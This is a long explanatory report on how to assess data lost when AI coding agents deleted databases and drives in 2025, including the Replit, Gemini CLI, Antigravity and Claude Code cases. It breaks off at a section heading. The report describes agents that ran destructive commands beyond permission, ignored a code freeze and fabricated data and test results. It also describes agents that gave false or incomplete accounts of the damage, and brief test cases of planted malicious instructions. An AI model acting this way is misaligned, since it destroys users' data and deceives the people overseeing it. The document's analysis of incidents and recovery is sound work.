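# Assessing what was lost when AI coding agents deleted databases and files in 2025

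## The 2025 deletions and the questions an assessment has to answer

A coding agent is an AI model that writes code and runs commands for a user. In 2025, several of these agents deleted data their users wanted to keep, including the live database of a business application, a photographer's drive and, in several cases, whole home directories. Users posted the logs, and journalists and other programmers passed judgment, often within days. Working out what a user lost takes longer, and public reports seldom include that assessment.

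### How a coding agent gets the power to delete

*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a system in which a language model decides which tools to call and acts on the results. An ordinary chatbot, by contrast, returns text. A coding agent's most important tool is the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. The model writes a command, the shell runs it and returns the output, and the model uses that output to write the next command. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) traces most of the risk to this move from suggesting code to executing it, because an error can now change files before a person has looked at the code.

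Products differ in where this loop runs. Command-line agents such as Google's Gemini CLI and Anthropic's Claude Code run in a text terminal, usually on the user's machine. Google's Antigravity runs the agent inside a full programming environment. Replit is an online service that builds applications from written requests and publishes them.

An operating system gives a program the rights of the account that started it, and a coding agent normally has no account of its own. The agent can therefore do whatever the user's shell can do, according to Docker, a software company that sells isolated environments for agents and so has an interest in the diagnosis. On a personal computer, that access covers the whole home directory, the folder that holds the user's documents, photos, settings and saved passwords. The command `rm -rf` deletes a folder and everything in it without a confirmation prompt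 and without moving anything to the Trash. Linux and macOS abbreviate the home directory to a tilde (`~`), so one stray character in that command can delete years of files. Databases control access with login credentials instead, and Wang and colleagues note that Replit's agent held the credentials for the live database.

An approval prompt usually stands between the model and the shell. Claude Code, by default, asks the user to confirm each shell command. This makes long jobs tedious, since most commands only list or read files, so the products offer ways to switch the prompts off: the flag `--dangerously-skip-permissions` in Claude Code, Turbo mode in Antigravity, and Auto-run in the coding tool Cursor. Leaving the prompts on does not always prevent deletions. Docker reports that one Claude Code user lost every personal file without having set the flag, because the permission system failed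 to detect what the command would expand to.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 487 public reports about AI agents, grades each event by how independently the agent acted. It rates Replit's agent "semi-autonomous" because the agent issued several consequential commands without approval for each one, but within a coding job that the user had delegated to it.

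### Production databases, backups and rollback

A production database is the one that a live application depends on. Developers try to keep it separate from the copies they use for development and testing, because tests often wipe tables and rebuild them. Wang and colleagues built an offline reconstruction of the Replit deletion in which the tests and the live site shared one database, so an agent that ran the tests to check its own fix erased the live records. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave an account of the real event that is consistent with this reconstruction. California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* quotes his post, which said that an agent "in development" had deleted production data.

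A backup is a separate copy from which an owner can restore lost data. A rollback returns a project or database to an earlier saved state. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, describes a rollback that discards everything after the chosen checkpoint, including the user's own edits and any database changes. An owner who rolls back after a deletion may recover the old records but lose any added after the checkpoint.

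Deletion is different from loss. A deletion is irreversible if no copy or trace lets the owner restore the contents by any means available to them. A finding that a deletion is irreversible applies only as of its date, because a later recovery attempt could succeed.

### The main episodes of 2025

Most of what is known about these deletions comes originally from users' posts on X, Reddit or GitHub (where developers share code and report bugs). The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) follows the posts of the user, Jason Lemkin. For Gemini CLI, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* gives the date and the mechanism, and Slashdot's *Google Gemini Deletes User's Files* carries Mashable's account of the request. The Register's *Google Antigravity vibe-codes user's entire drive out of existence* (2025) draws on an interview with the photographer,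 and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433* (2026) gives the date. Docker gives dates for three Claude Code cases. The user in the December case also described it on Reddit in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, and Willison (2025) recorded the command that deleted the files a day later.

| Date in 2025 | Coding agent | What it was asked to do | What it deleted | Source |
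|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 July (user's post) | Replit | Build an application, under orders to change no code without permission | The production database | The Register; The Stack |
| 21 July | Gemini CLI | Move the files from a user's coding experiments | All but one of the files, by overwriting them | AI Incident Database; Slashdot |
| 21 October (bug report) | Claude Code | Docker names no task | Every file the user owned on a Linux system | Docker |
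| 27 November | Antigravity | Help build an app that sorts photos by rating; the deletion came while clearing the project's cache | The entire D: drive | The Register; AI Incident Database |
| 28 November (bug report) | Claude Code | Docker names no request; the agent was removing a stray folder with the name `~`, its own earlier mistake | The home directory | Docker |
| 8 December (user's post) | Claude Code | Clean up packages in an old code repository | The home directory of a Mac | Docker; Reddit post |

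Accounts of the Antigravity request differ slightly. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that the user asked the agent to clear the cache, while The Register describes only the larger job of building the photo software. The difference matters when assessing the agent's conduct, because only the first is a request to delete something.

These six episodes drew most of the attention, but there were others. Around the end of June, a Cursor user reported in *Evil Claude Cursor* that the tool had emptied a home folder. Another user, fegome90-cmd, reported in *Cursor AI Executes Destructive Command ('rm -rf ~') During Development Session* losing personal documents on 13 August and having no backup from Time Machine, the Mac's built-in backup program.

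Estimates of how many more there were depend on what the researchers counted. Al Hasan and Biswas confirmed 547 safety failures in GitHub bug reports for coding tools, 170 of them with data loss, though their count is not limited to 2025. Wang and colleagues included only incidents that they could verify and in which the agent's own choice of action caused the harm. They found 63 first reported in 2025, across all kinds of agent, and 13 of those involved no attacker. Al Hasan and Biswas accepted complaints in a bug tracker as sufficient evidence, which probably explains a good part of the gap.

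None of the 2025 episodes above involves a computer-use agent (an AI model that operates a computer's ordinary programs and files on a user's behalf) working outside coding. In August of that year, however, Anthropic reported that its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, had deleted emails without confirmation during a test, after reading a malicious message that testers had planted. Wang and colleagues name two deletions outside coding from real use, one of a folder of family photos and one of more than 200 emails, but both date from 2026. Catalogues include only reported incidents, so there may well have been earlier losses of that kind. The distinction between coding and other uses is also blurry, because several of the 2025 users lost files that had nothing to do with code. The Antigravity user was a photographer and graphic designer who knew a bit of HTML, CSS and JavaScript.

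### Four questions

Public discussion of these episodes mixed four questions: what is gone, what it was worth, how badly the agent behaved, and who should bear the loss. In the December Reddit post, a typical example, the writer wanted to know whether the deletion was reversible and mourned the lost work. When tamnd posted *Claude CLI deleted my home directory and wiped my Mac* to the forum Hacker News, one commenter was not surprised and observed that the skip-permissions flag does exactly what its name describes. That may be a good point about blame, but it does not help assess the loss of the files.

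Researchers have also merged these questions. Al Hasan and Biswas score each failure from 1 to 5 for severity. A 5 means immediate, irreversible harm, and their examples are the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code and $2,400 of wasted cloud spending. A 4 means severe but recoverable harm, such as when an agent fabricated a project's change history to conceal errors. The score combines permanence, money, repair effort and dishonesty. That is reasonable enough for ranking bug reports, but a reader can't tell from a 5 whether the data was recovered or what it was worth to its owner.

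What was lost depends on which copies survive, and early reports often get this wrong. The OECD incident monitor's entry *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) lists permanent data loss, although Lemkin had recovered the database by rollback. The agent's own report is weak evidence. When Wang and colleagues rebuilt incidents and ran current models on them, the final message from Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful sessions.

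The value of the data depends on its owner and what the owner would have done with it. The public record contains the least information about this. Kumar and colleagues can establish whether a real party suffered a consequence, and someone did in 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker. They had also planned to record reversibility and financial loss, but their sources covered neither well enough to use.

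An agent's conduct is what it did given its instructions and the information it had. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, scores 44 incidents for overreach and for deception, regardless of the size of the loss. Wang and colleagues distinguish between an agent that acts on the wrong target and one that breaks an explicit rule from its user. Of 72 incidents that did harm outside tests and demonstrations, they attribute 23 to a wrong target and 7 to a broken rule. A command that reaches the home directory because of a stray character is a wrong-target error, however bad the result. Treating it as defiance because so much was at stake would be outcome bias, which means judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what could be known at the time.

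Who should bear the cost depends on other factors, such as the terms of service, the vendor's promises, and the settings and precautions the user chose. The photographer, who had run Antigravity in Turbo mode, thought responsibility was shared between the user who trusted the tool and the company that built it without guardrails. Masad promised Lemkin a refund, but that returns only what a customer paid for the service, which may be far less than the data was worth.

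How badly an agent behaved can differ widely from how much the user lost, as two invented cases show. Ana tells a coding agent to leave her `build` folder alone, but the agent deletes it. The folder held files that her software regenerates on every run, and they are back two minutes later. Ben tells the same agent to delete his `old_phone` folder. The agent lists the contents, asks whether he is sure, and deletes only that folder after he says yes. It held the only recordings of his late mother's voice, which he would have paid a great deal to keep. Judging the agent's conduct by the size of the loss would be wrong in both cases, because the agent disobeyed Ana and did what Ben asked.

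If Ben found the phone in a drawer with the recordings still on it, he would lose only an afternoon copying them, but the agent's conduct would be the same. Who should pay is an open question in either case. Ana might reasonably want her subscription fee back even though she lost almost nothing, and Ben might have no claim on anyone.

### The order of work

An assessment starts with an inventory of which files or records the agent deleted, which copies survive, and what has been recovered so far. Nobody can price a loss before knowing its extent, and the Replit deletion is the case to study for what happens when people reach verdicts before taking the inventory. The assessment then covers the costs that tend to be recorded in receipts or timesheets. These are restoration cost (getting surviving copies back into use), re-creation cost (making again what no copy preserves) and loss of use (what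 the owner could not do or earn in the meantime).

Receipts would cover almost none of what Ben lost, so the next step is to ask the owner what getting the data back would be worth. The owner may not have thought of every use for the data, so the estimate also needs some allowance for the uses left out. What vendors admitted and paid, and how commentators and incident databases graded the damage, can wait until then, because payments and grades need an estimate of the loss to be compared with.

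## Finding out what was deleted and whether it can be recovered

To calculate the loss so far, the owner starts with everything the agent deleted and subtracts the files that should have been deleted anyway, the files that still exist elsewhere and the files that a recovery attempt brings back. For several of the 2025 episodes, the public accounts give only the total deleted, and for the December deletion on a Mac they do not give even that.

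### Why the owner should stop using the disk

On an ordinary hard disk, deleting a file removes only the record of where its data is stored. The CyberSec Guru's *Anatomy of a Catastrophe*, a security blog's account of a deletion in July 2026, explains that the data stays on the platters until the computer overwrites it. A recovery program can scan the disk for that data. But the operating system treats the space as free, so any new file may overwrite the data, including the recovery program if the owner installs it on the same drive.

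A reply in the Cursor user forum thread *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C* therefore advised first saving and installing nothing on the affected drive, then trying a tool such as Recuva. Antigravity gave similar advice after wiping another user's C: drive. In a message that appears in the forum post *CRITICAL BUG*, it urged the user to stop using the computer because disk recovery was the only option left. The advice to stop using the computer is sound, but the claim that no other option remained was a guess, since another drive or a cloud service may hold copies that the agent cannot see.

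Deleted files are much harder to recover from solid-state drives. When a user deletes a file, the operating system sends the drive a TRIM command, which marks the file's blocks as no longer needed. The drive's controller then erases those blocks in the background to prepare them for new data, so the file's contents are lost even if nothing overwrites them.

In the July 2026 case, Claude Code ran a faulty command on the computer of the director of a digital archive for The Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The deletion lasted about four minutes. Afterwards, the recovery tools Recuva and EaseUS could still list the missing files from the drive's master file table, the index of names and locations that Windows keeps, but the files' contents came back as zeros. The CyberSec Guru infers that the drive's controller had physically erased the data within those four minutes. That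 may be too strong, because many drives return zeros for a trimmed block before they have erased it, but the owner can't read the data in either case.

A recovery program may list ten thousand files when it has found only their names. The user who wrote *GPT Sol5.6 deleted 1.5 TB of documents and part of OS* followed the usual advice to recover files to a second drive, but about 95% of the recovered files were partly overwritten or full of zeros. This is one person's account, but it fits how the drives work. Owners should open a sample of the files before counting any as recovered.

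### What a log can establish

The next step is to check the log to see which commands ran, since an agent's own summary is weak evidence. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran thousands of trials with small AI models. After doing damage, agents failed to give a usable account of it in at least a fifth of cases, usually because they had run out of turns. In at least 4% of the reports they did write, agents missed or denied the change. An agent can also make a loss seem more permanent than it is, as when Replit's agent wrongly told its user that a rollback was impossible.

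A command's output is often more informative than the command itself. In January 2026 a Cursor user lost most of a D: drive, and the thread *Cursor Deleted my D Drive* reproduces the agent's explanation. The agent had tried to remove one stray folder called `US`, but the log listed paths from the top level of the drive, which showed that the command had targeted the drive itself. The log also marked protected paths with "Access is denied", which identified some of the files that survived.

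Investigators also need to work out what a command became when it ran, because a shell replaces abbreviations and placeholders first. The Mythic Society command was meant to empty a cache folder, and it used the placeholder `$1` for the folder's name. One shell passed the command to another, but the first replaced `$1` with nothing, so the second received `rm -rf ""/*`, an instruction to delete everything from the top of the file system down. The agent was working in WSL2, a Linux system that runs inside Windows and can reach the Windows drives. The deletion therefore continued into drives C: and D:, and checking only the Linux files would have missed part of the damage.

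Even a perfect log of an `rm -rf` command shows only which folder was deleted, not what was in it. To find that out, the owner needs an earlier record of the contents, such as an old backup, a photo program's catalogue, a cloud drive's web page, or the master file table. On a home computer, most folders may have no such record.

### Recovery routes

The Recycle Bin on Windows and the Trash on a Mac take seconds to check, but in these cases they are nearly always empty. They hold files that a person deletes through the desktop, and coding agents use terminal commands that bypass them.

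The next possible source for recovery is a snapshot, a record of a disk at one moment, such as Windows makes with Shadow Copy. It helps only if the owner or the system created it before the deletion. Version control, usually Git, is better for code. Developers record successive versions of a project in Git and can send them to a remote service such as GitHub. According to Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards*, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had no daily backup but recovered most of the data from Git, the software manager Nix and the agents' session logs.

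However, Git can restore only what someone added to it. The Cursor user whose D: drive was emptied had most project files in Git, but lost work stored elsewhere and project files that Git was set to ignore.

Cloud services often keep deleted files for a while. In early 2026 the investor Nick Davidov asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general-purpose agent, to organise a desktop, and it deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* reports that the Trash, Time Machine and disk recovery all failed. Davidov then called Apple, whose staff pointed to an iCloud feature that keeps files for 30 days after they disappear from the drive. This restored the photos, but it might not have worked if Davidov had spent a month on recovery software first.

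A hosting company may hold backups that its customers cannot see. Kaya and colleagues recount how a coding agent deleted DataTalks.Club's production database and its automated snapshots in February 2026. Amazon's support staff had another snapshot, kept internally, and the data was back a day later.

Something similar happened in April at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, when a Cursor agent deleted the production database and the backups stored beside it. Jacobs, in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, reported that the newest usable backup was three months old and treated the data since then as permanently lost. ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took* reports that the hosting company, Railway, has since recovered the data. Jacobs's conclusion was reasonable when the old backup was the only known copy, but it was wrong, and an assessment made that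 week would have included the value of three months of bookings that PocketOS later got back.

Forensic tools such as Recuva come last in this order only because they are the least reliable. They depend on an undisturbed disk, so the owner should not use the machine while trying the recovery methods that work from another device.

Time limits also affect the order. By default, ClickHouse, a database system for analysing large amounts of data, can restore a dropped table only within 480 seconds of the drop. Kaya and colleagues note that in the Replit, DataTalks.Club and PocketOS recoveries, the surviving copy was in a layer that the agent could not reach. The same is true of Davidov's photos.

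### Gemini CLI: one file left under a folder's name

Anuraag Gupta, a product manager comparing Gemini CLI with Claude Code, asked Gemini CLI to move some coding experiments into a new folder. WinBuzzer's *Google's Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses "Catastrophic" Failure* (2025) bases its account of what happened next on Gupta's own analysis.

The agent ran `mkdir` to create a folder. The command failed, but the agent did not detect the failure and began moving files to the nonexistent folder. The Windows `move` command puts a file in the destination folder if that folder exists, and otherwise treats the destination as a new name for the file. The first file therefore took the name Gupta had chosen for the folder, and each later file took the same name and replaced the one before it. Only one file remained, with the missing folder's name and the contents of the last file moved.

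The agent gave a different account in its confession, which frontpage reproduces with a Hacker News discussion of the case. The agent guessed correctly that `mkdir` had failed, but then said the moves had sent the files "to an unknown location" that its security settings prevented it from searching. An owner who believed this would look through other folders, but according to Gupta's analysis the files were not there.

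Some of the lost data may have been recoverable from the disk. When a move replaces a file, the file system frees the old file's space, much as it does after an ordinary deletion. The old contents could have stayed there until something else used the space or TRIM removed them. WinBuzzer calls the loss permanent but doesn't report that anyone tried recovery software, only that the agent tried to move the files back out of the folder that had never existed.

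Gupta is the only source for the request, the missing folder and the sequence of commands. The agent's confession also mentions the failed `mkdir` and the moves that followed, but that text comes from Gupta too. Gupta inferred the overwriting from how `move` works, which is plausible. The word "irreversible" came from the agent. WinBuzzer doesn't say how many files there were or whether other copies existed, so the size of the loss is unknown.

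### Antigravity: an empty drive and a second drive

The command `rmdir /s /q d:\` emptied the photographer's D: drive. The `/s` option removes a folder with everything in it, and `/q` skips the confirmation prompt. `rmdir` bypasses the Recycle Bin with or without `/q`, although How-To Geek's *Google Antigravity IDE deleted someone's entire drive* (2025) attributes the bypass to that option. The agent had been trying to clear a project's cache, possibly a folder called `.vite`, but a mistake in handling the path made the command target the top of the drive.

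How-To Geek's account of the command comes from the agent's reading of its own logs, which is stronger evidence than an agent's memory of events but weaker than the log itself. According to The Register, the owner, whom the press calls Tassos M, also published a video showing more of the Antigravity console. The drive was empty, as it would be after such a command.

Tassos, the owner, said he tried Recuva, but it could not recover most of the lost media files. His most important remark for working out what was lost, made on Reddit and reported by The Register, was that most of what the agent deleted was already on another drive. His statements have led to reports that seem to conflict. How-To Geek says Tassos lost everything on the partition, while The Register says most of it was safe. Both are right if How-To Geek counts every deleted file as lost and The Register counts only files with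 no remaining copy.

The Register is also wrong that skipping the Recycle Bin made recovery impossible. It only meant that the files couldn't be restored from the bin. Recuva's failure left little chance of recovering them with undelete software.

The files still missing were therefore those that had no copy on the second drive and that Recuva did not recover. Nobody has published a list of them or their total size. How-To Geek mentions media files, but neither outlet reports that the drive held client photographs, though the owner's work might suggest it did. The missing files could be anything from the owner's best recent pictures to old downloads.

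### Claude Code: two home directories with no list

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* summarises Mike Wolak's bug report of 21 October 2025, which described a deletion on Ubuntu Linux under WSL2. The agent ran `rm -rf` from the root of the file system. It deleted every file Wolak owned, and the logs showed thousands of "Permission denied" messages for system folders such as `/bin`, `/boot` and `/etc`.

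Accounts of the command disagree. Yurukusa's *Claude Code Deleted a User's Entire Home Directory* gives it as `rm -rf ~/`, which would target only the home directory. The error messages favour Docker's version, since a command confined to the home directory should not have touched `/bin`. The difference affects the inventory of what was lost, because a deletion that starts from the root under WSL2 can also reach the Windows drives, as it did at The Mythic Society. The phrase "every user-owned file on the system" may or may not include those drives.

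The mechanism thus has some support from logs, at second hand. The extent is Wolak's word, and Docker lists no contents.

The command behind the December deletion on a Mac was `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`. The first three names are folders in the old repository, and the last is the home directory. The command appears in a reply by Claude in *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, which Willison also quotes. The reply refers to "your log" and to "the Claude Code instance" as if to another program, so it probably came from a separate session where the user had pasted the log. That would also answer a commenter who wondered how Claude Code could still respond after deleting its own login details.

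The same reply contains the only list of what was lost: the Desktop, Documents, Downloads, the Keychain (where macOS keeps passwords), Claude's credentials and application data. This list was an inference from the command. The reply introduces it as what the command "would wipe out", and almost any Mac has these folders. The reply also mentions four signs that deletion did take place: an empty desktop, a missing keychain, missing credentials and an error about the current folder no longer existing. The contents of the user's Documents folder are not listed anywhere, and the user mentions only lost work.

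Docker's account adds that the losses included years of project files and family photos, and that TRIM had zeroed the data by the time anyone attempted recovery. The text of the Reddit post mentions neither photos nor a recovery attempt. Docker says there was no recovery, but then quotes only the user's exclamation of dismay. TRIM is standard on modern Macs, so disk recovery probably would have failed, but that prediction doesn't account for any copies in Time Machine, iCloud or a remote Git repository.

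The post gives outsiders no way to check the loss, as one commenter in tamnd's Hacker News thread pointed out. The commenter also doubted the whole story, arguing that someone able to run an agent and read its logs would surely have a backup. That is weak evidence, since Guillemot is a professional developer and had none.

### Counts of files and what the files contained

A deletion in September 2026 shows how little one can learn from a precise count. A developer had given Claude Code 11 repair jobs on software that analyses historical stock-options data, with instructions to work on copies and leave the originals alone. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that ten jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test environment that contained 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that look ordinary but point to another location, in this case the live files. When the agent cleared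 out the test environment, it followed the junctions and deleted the files they pointed to.

The deletion removed about 55,550 files in 103 seconds. Roughly 7,330 of them belonged to the old test environment and were meant to be deleted, so the headline figure of 48,218 counts only the files that should have been kept.

The developer used Git, but the repository was on the same computer as the files. Git stores the contents of files in an object database and the names of tracked files in a separate index. The agent's command destroyed the object database and left the index intact, so Git could still list thousands of file names but could not restore any of the files. Infobae concludes that a local Git repository is not an independent backup, because one command can destroy both the files and their history.

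The index stores each file's name alongside a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents. If the developer found an old copy on a laptop, they could use the hash to check whether it was the same version, but nobody can reconstruct the contents from the hash.

TechRadar does not break down the 48,218 files by type. A project of this sort might hold a few hundred handwritten programs and tens of thousands of data files that a supplier could send again. It might also hold results that took months to compute. All the figures in TechRadar and Infobae come from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, so the agreement between the two outlets does not confirm them.

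The size of a deletion, like the number of items deleted, is a poor guide to what was lost. The Cursor user's D: drive lost more than 350 gigabytes. The user first reported five hours of failed recovery attempts and a last manual backup six weeks old, which suggested a loss of up to six weeks' work. After more than 15 hours, the final estimate was 19 days of work outside Git, plus programs and ignored files. The CyberSec Guru reported in its headline that five years of heritage data had been erased at The Mythic Society, but its article put the loss at roughly 15% of the archive's records. That could still be a terrible loss, since many of the photographs were the only ones of their sites.

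### Destructive commands that cause no loss

`DROP TABLE`, the line most likely to alarm someone reading a database log, deletes a table and every row in it. Programs often use it on scratch tables, which hold intermediate results and which the program recreates on its next run, so the owner loses nothing. But the command looks the same in the log whether the table held scratch results or five years of customer orders.

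*Press TechRound interviews Secure.com CEO on the future of AI security*, a page from a security vendor, describes a developer's agent that ran a reset tool on the wrong database. The tool was supposed to reset a scratch database before replaying changes to its structure, but the agent ran it on the live one. By the developer's account, this cleared all 22 tables, with about 130 tool records and 21 comparison setups. The same reset would have been routine on the scratch database, and an assessor could not distinguish the two cases by counting dropped tables, because the count would be 22 in both.

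A deletion command may cause no loss even if it reached the right target and completed. Kaya and colleagues scripted a test in which a user opens a transaction (a group of changes that the database can cancel together), drops the orders table and then cancels. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they make a `DROP` permanent at once. Whether these three commands in a log mean a lost table therefore depends on the database system.

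Researchers can make this mistake too, and Kaya and colleagues report that they partly did. Their measure of "attempted damage" counted any statement that deleted or updated data, so it flagged 90% of the trials in a control task that asked the agent for one limited deletion. Under that measure, attempted damage varied about four times as much between database systems as between AI models. When they recounted using only the hazardous tasks and included some changes they had missed, the ratio fell to 1.9, and the margin of error was wide enough that the variation could be equal.

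### What decides the damage when an agent errs in a database

The main purpose of that experiment was to find out how much of the damage depends on the AI model, the limits placed in front of the database, and the database system itself. The three researchers, who belong to the project behind the database tool LibreDB Studio, registered their hypotheses before collecting data.

The first part used a script instead of AI to apply 22 typical mistakes, such as dropping a table or running a cleanup for test data against live data, to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Without a backup, 15 of the 17 mistakes that applied to SQLite caused permanent loss, as did 17 of 21 on PostgreSQL and 18 of 21 on both MySQL and MariaDB. No mistake caused permanent loss when the researchers had made the minimum backup described in each system's documentation. However, they made that backup immediately before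 the mistakes, with no new data in between, so the result shows only that the documented procedures work. An owner whose backup is six weeks old would still lose data added since then.

The second part tested AI agents on an invented online shop in nine database systems. The four main models were small, with 8 to 12 billion parameters and downloadable weights, and ran on a laptop. The agents received ordinary requests with a hidden hazard, such as freeing some space on a disk that was 95% full. The researchers marked every fiftieth record in the live data as protected. After each trial, a program counted the protected records that were missing or wrongly altered by comparing the database with its earlier state, without using the agent's report. For the two systems with a built-in undo, Cassandra and ClickHouse, the researchers later replayed the damaging commands and tried to recover the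 data.

The table shows how many of each system's 432 trials involved losses when the agent had the access that a standard installation provides.

| Database system | Protected records lost at first | Still lost after recovery | Original records still lost, not only a backup copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 62 | 0 | 0 |
| ClickHouse | 68 | 17 | 17 |
| Kafka | 49 | 49 | 14 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 30 | 5 |
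| MySQL | 66 | 66 | 31 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 47 | 14 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 59 | 21 |
| SQLite | 67 | 67 | 27 |
| Valkey | 57 | 57 | 48 |

ClickHouse started with the most losses of any system and Cassandra with the fourth most, but after recovery these two had the fewest. Cassandra automatically takes a snapshot before it empties or drops a table, and these snapshots covered every Cassandra loss in the trials. ClickHouse can restore a dropped table but not deleted rows. However, the researchers attempted recovery within seconds, and an owner who noticed a dropped ClickHouse table after ten minutes would have been too late to restore it.

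Of the 392 trials with a permanent loss, 215 lost only a backup copy of the orders table. Losing the backup leaves a shop less protected, but it still has all its orders. In 154 of those 215 trials, the agent had followed an instruction to remove everything except five named tables, and the backup was not among the five. In one of the 17 ClickHouse losses, the agent had renamed the orders table and never changed the name back. Every row was intact, but the scoring program counted the table as lost because the application could no longer find it.

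The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of database. Permanent losses occurred in 3.0% to 16.8% of trials depending on the model, and in 0% to 15.5% depending on the database. Restricting the agent's permissions helped when the restriction covered the command that did the damage. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and blocking those commands eliminated the loss of original records. On PostgreSQL, the number of trials that lost original records stayed at 21 because agents could still delete individual rows. In roughly half of those trials, the agents were following a malicious instruction planted in a support note.

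These percentages should not be applied to the 2025 episodes, because Kaya and colleagues tested no commercial coding agent and used far smaller models than those behind Replit or Claude Code. Their 432 trials per system also provide less evidence than 432 independent trials would, since they come from 12 tasks in three wordings each, and repeated trials nearly always ended the same way. However, the gap between the first and second columns comes from what the database keeps after a deletion, regardless of which model made the mistake.

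A restored database may also differ from the original in ways that counting records would miss. One of the scripted mistakes created a new administrator account. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the backup of the shop's data brought back every protected record but didn't remove that account, so an owner using either system would need to check the list of users as well as the tables.

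## The Replit deletion and its conflicting assessments

For about a day in July 2025, Jason Lemkin believed that Replit's agent had permanently destroyed a database. The harshest assessments of the loss come from that day, and some outlets kept repeating them after Lemkin had recovered the data.

### The project and the freeze

Lemkin is an investor and founded SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for founders of business-software companies. In *Replit's AI Agent Goes Rogue*, Rebholz (2025) built a day-by-day timeline from Lemkin's posts on X. According to the timeline, he started building an app on Replit on 10 July and expected to need 30 days to reach a releasable version. On 12 July he blogged that he had built a prototype in a few hours. Lemkin does not write code, so he worked entirely through written prompts and spent about 80% of his time clicking through the app to look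 for bugs.

On 13 July the app stopped working properly. While trying to fix faults, the agent added invented people to the app's database and overwrote the database without asking. Lemkin found more made-up data over the next few days. On 16 July the agent wrote that it had produced test results from values written into the code instead of real data.

Lemkin was still enjoying Replit on 17 July. In a post that The Register quotes from that day, he reported $607.70 in charges over three and a half days, on top of a $25 monthly plan, and "another $200+" for the day before. He wrote that he wasn't even mad about it.

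Lemkin tried to prevent unwanted changes by giving the agent instructions. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project's `replit.md` file, which held standing directions for the agent, required it to show every proposed change and wait for explicit permission. He had also declared a "code and action freeze". Both existed only as text for the model to read. SaaStr later wrote that Replit offered no way to enforce a freeze, so the agent could still run any command it could run before.

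### The deletion and the rollback

The deletion came to light in the early hours of Friday, 18 July. Gil places it on day 8 of the project in *Replit's AI Agent Wipes Company's Codebase During Vibecoding Session*, while Tom's Hardware reports in *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* that Lemkin discovered it on day 9. Rebholz notes that Lemkin worked past midnight, which would account for the difference.

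According to the agent's messages, the database appeared empty, and the agent then "panicked" and ran `npm run db:push` without permission. In JavaScript projects, a script with that name usually changes a database's structure to match the one described in the code, which can mean deleting tables or columns. The agent confirmed that it had deleted the whole production database and said the damage covered 1,206 executives and "1,196+" companies.

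This explanation leaves open what deleted the records. If the database already looked empty, either something had removed the records before the command ran, or the agent's queries were faulty and the command deleted records that were still there. The Stack pointed out that Lemkin had not posted his exact prompts or the full sequence of events, so outsiders can't tell which. There is much stronger evidence that a deletion took place, because Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July. Replit could check its own systems and had no reason to admit to a deletion that had not happened.

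The record counts are weaker evidence. A database query returns an exact number, so the plus sign after 1,196 suggests the agent took the figure from somewhere else, perhaps an earlier message. SaaStr and the press repeated the agent's numbers without publishing a separate count.

Lemkin asked whether he could get the data back. The agent replied that it had "destroyed all database versions" and that a rollback could not restore a database. Both statements were false. On 19 July he posted that he had tried the rollback and it had worked.

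Replit had offered database rollback for two months by then. Soto (2025) explains how it works in *Replit App History*, published on the website of Neon, the company that supplied Replit's databases. Replit saves a checkpoint when, for example, the agent finishes a feature or the user publishes the app. Each checkpoint records the code and a moment in the database's history, which Neon typically keeps for up to seven days. To roll back, Replit has Neon create a branch, a copy of the database as it stood at the checkpoint, and replaces the current database with it. If Lemkin's rollback worked this way, the agent's command would have changed the current version of the database but left its history intact.

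In TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, Masad said the agent gave the false answer because it lacked access to the right internal documentation. Lemkin had no training as a programmer, so he had little basis for doubting the agent's answer.

Development work and the live app shared one database, as in the reconstruction by Wang and colleagues. This may have helped Lemkin after the deletion, because the Replit documentation quoted by The Stack describes a rollback of the "entire development environment", which in this project included the live records.

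### The 4,000 invented people

In a video on LinkedIn, Lemkin also complained that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. These are separate from the roughly 2,400 records the agent deleted. SaaStr had no use for invented contacts, so losing them would not have harmed it.

Some reports combined the fabrication with the deletion. SFist's *Local Company's AI Agent Panics, Deletes Production Data, Then Hallucinates a Cover-Up* (2025) presents the fabricated user data as part of an attempt to hide the deletion. But Rebholz and Gil both place the first invented people around 13 July, five days before the deletion. Neither dates the 4,000-record database, so some of the people may have been invented later.

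Accounts also differ on the context of Lemkin's often-quoted remark that he had told the agent eleven times in capital letters not to do something. SaaStr's account applies it to the code freeze, while The Economic Times' *AI goes rogue* (2025) places it after the complaint about fictional users.

The invented people matter to the inventory if they replaced real ones. Gil writes that by day four the agent had begun overwriting the company's actual database with fake entries. That would have been a separate, smaller deletion, and a rollback to the evening of 17 July would have restored the fake entries too. Lemkin would have needed a version from before 13 July to recover the originals. With seven days of history, that version would have been available until about 20 July, but restoring it would have lost the real records added since. No outlet reports whether Lemkin checked for overwritten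 records, or whether all 1,206 executives existed.

### The judgments side by side

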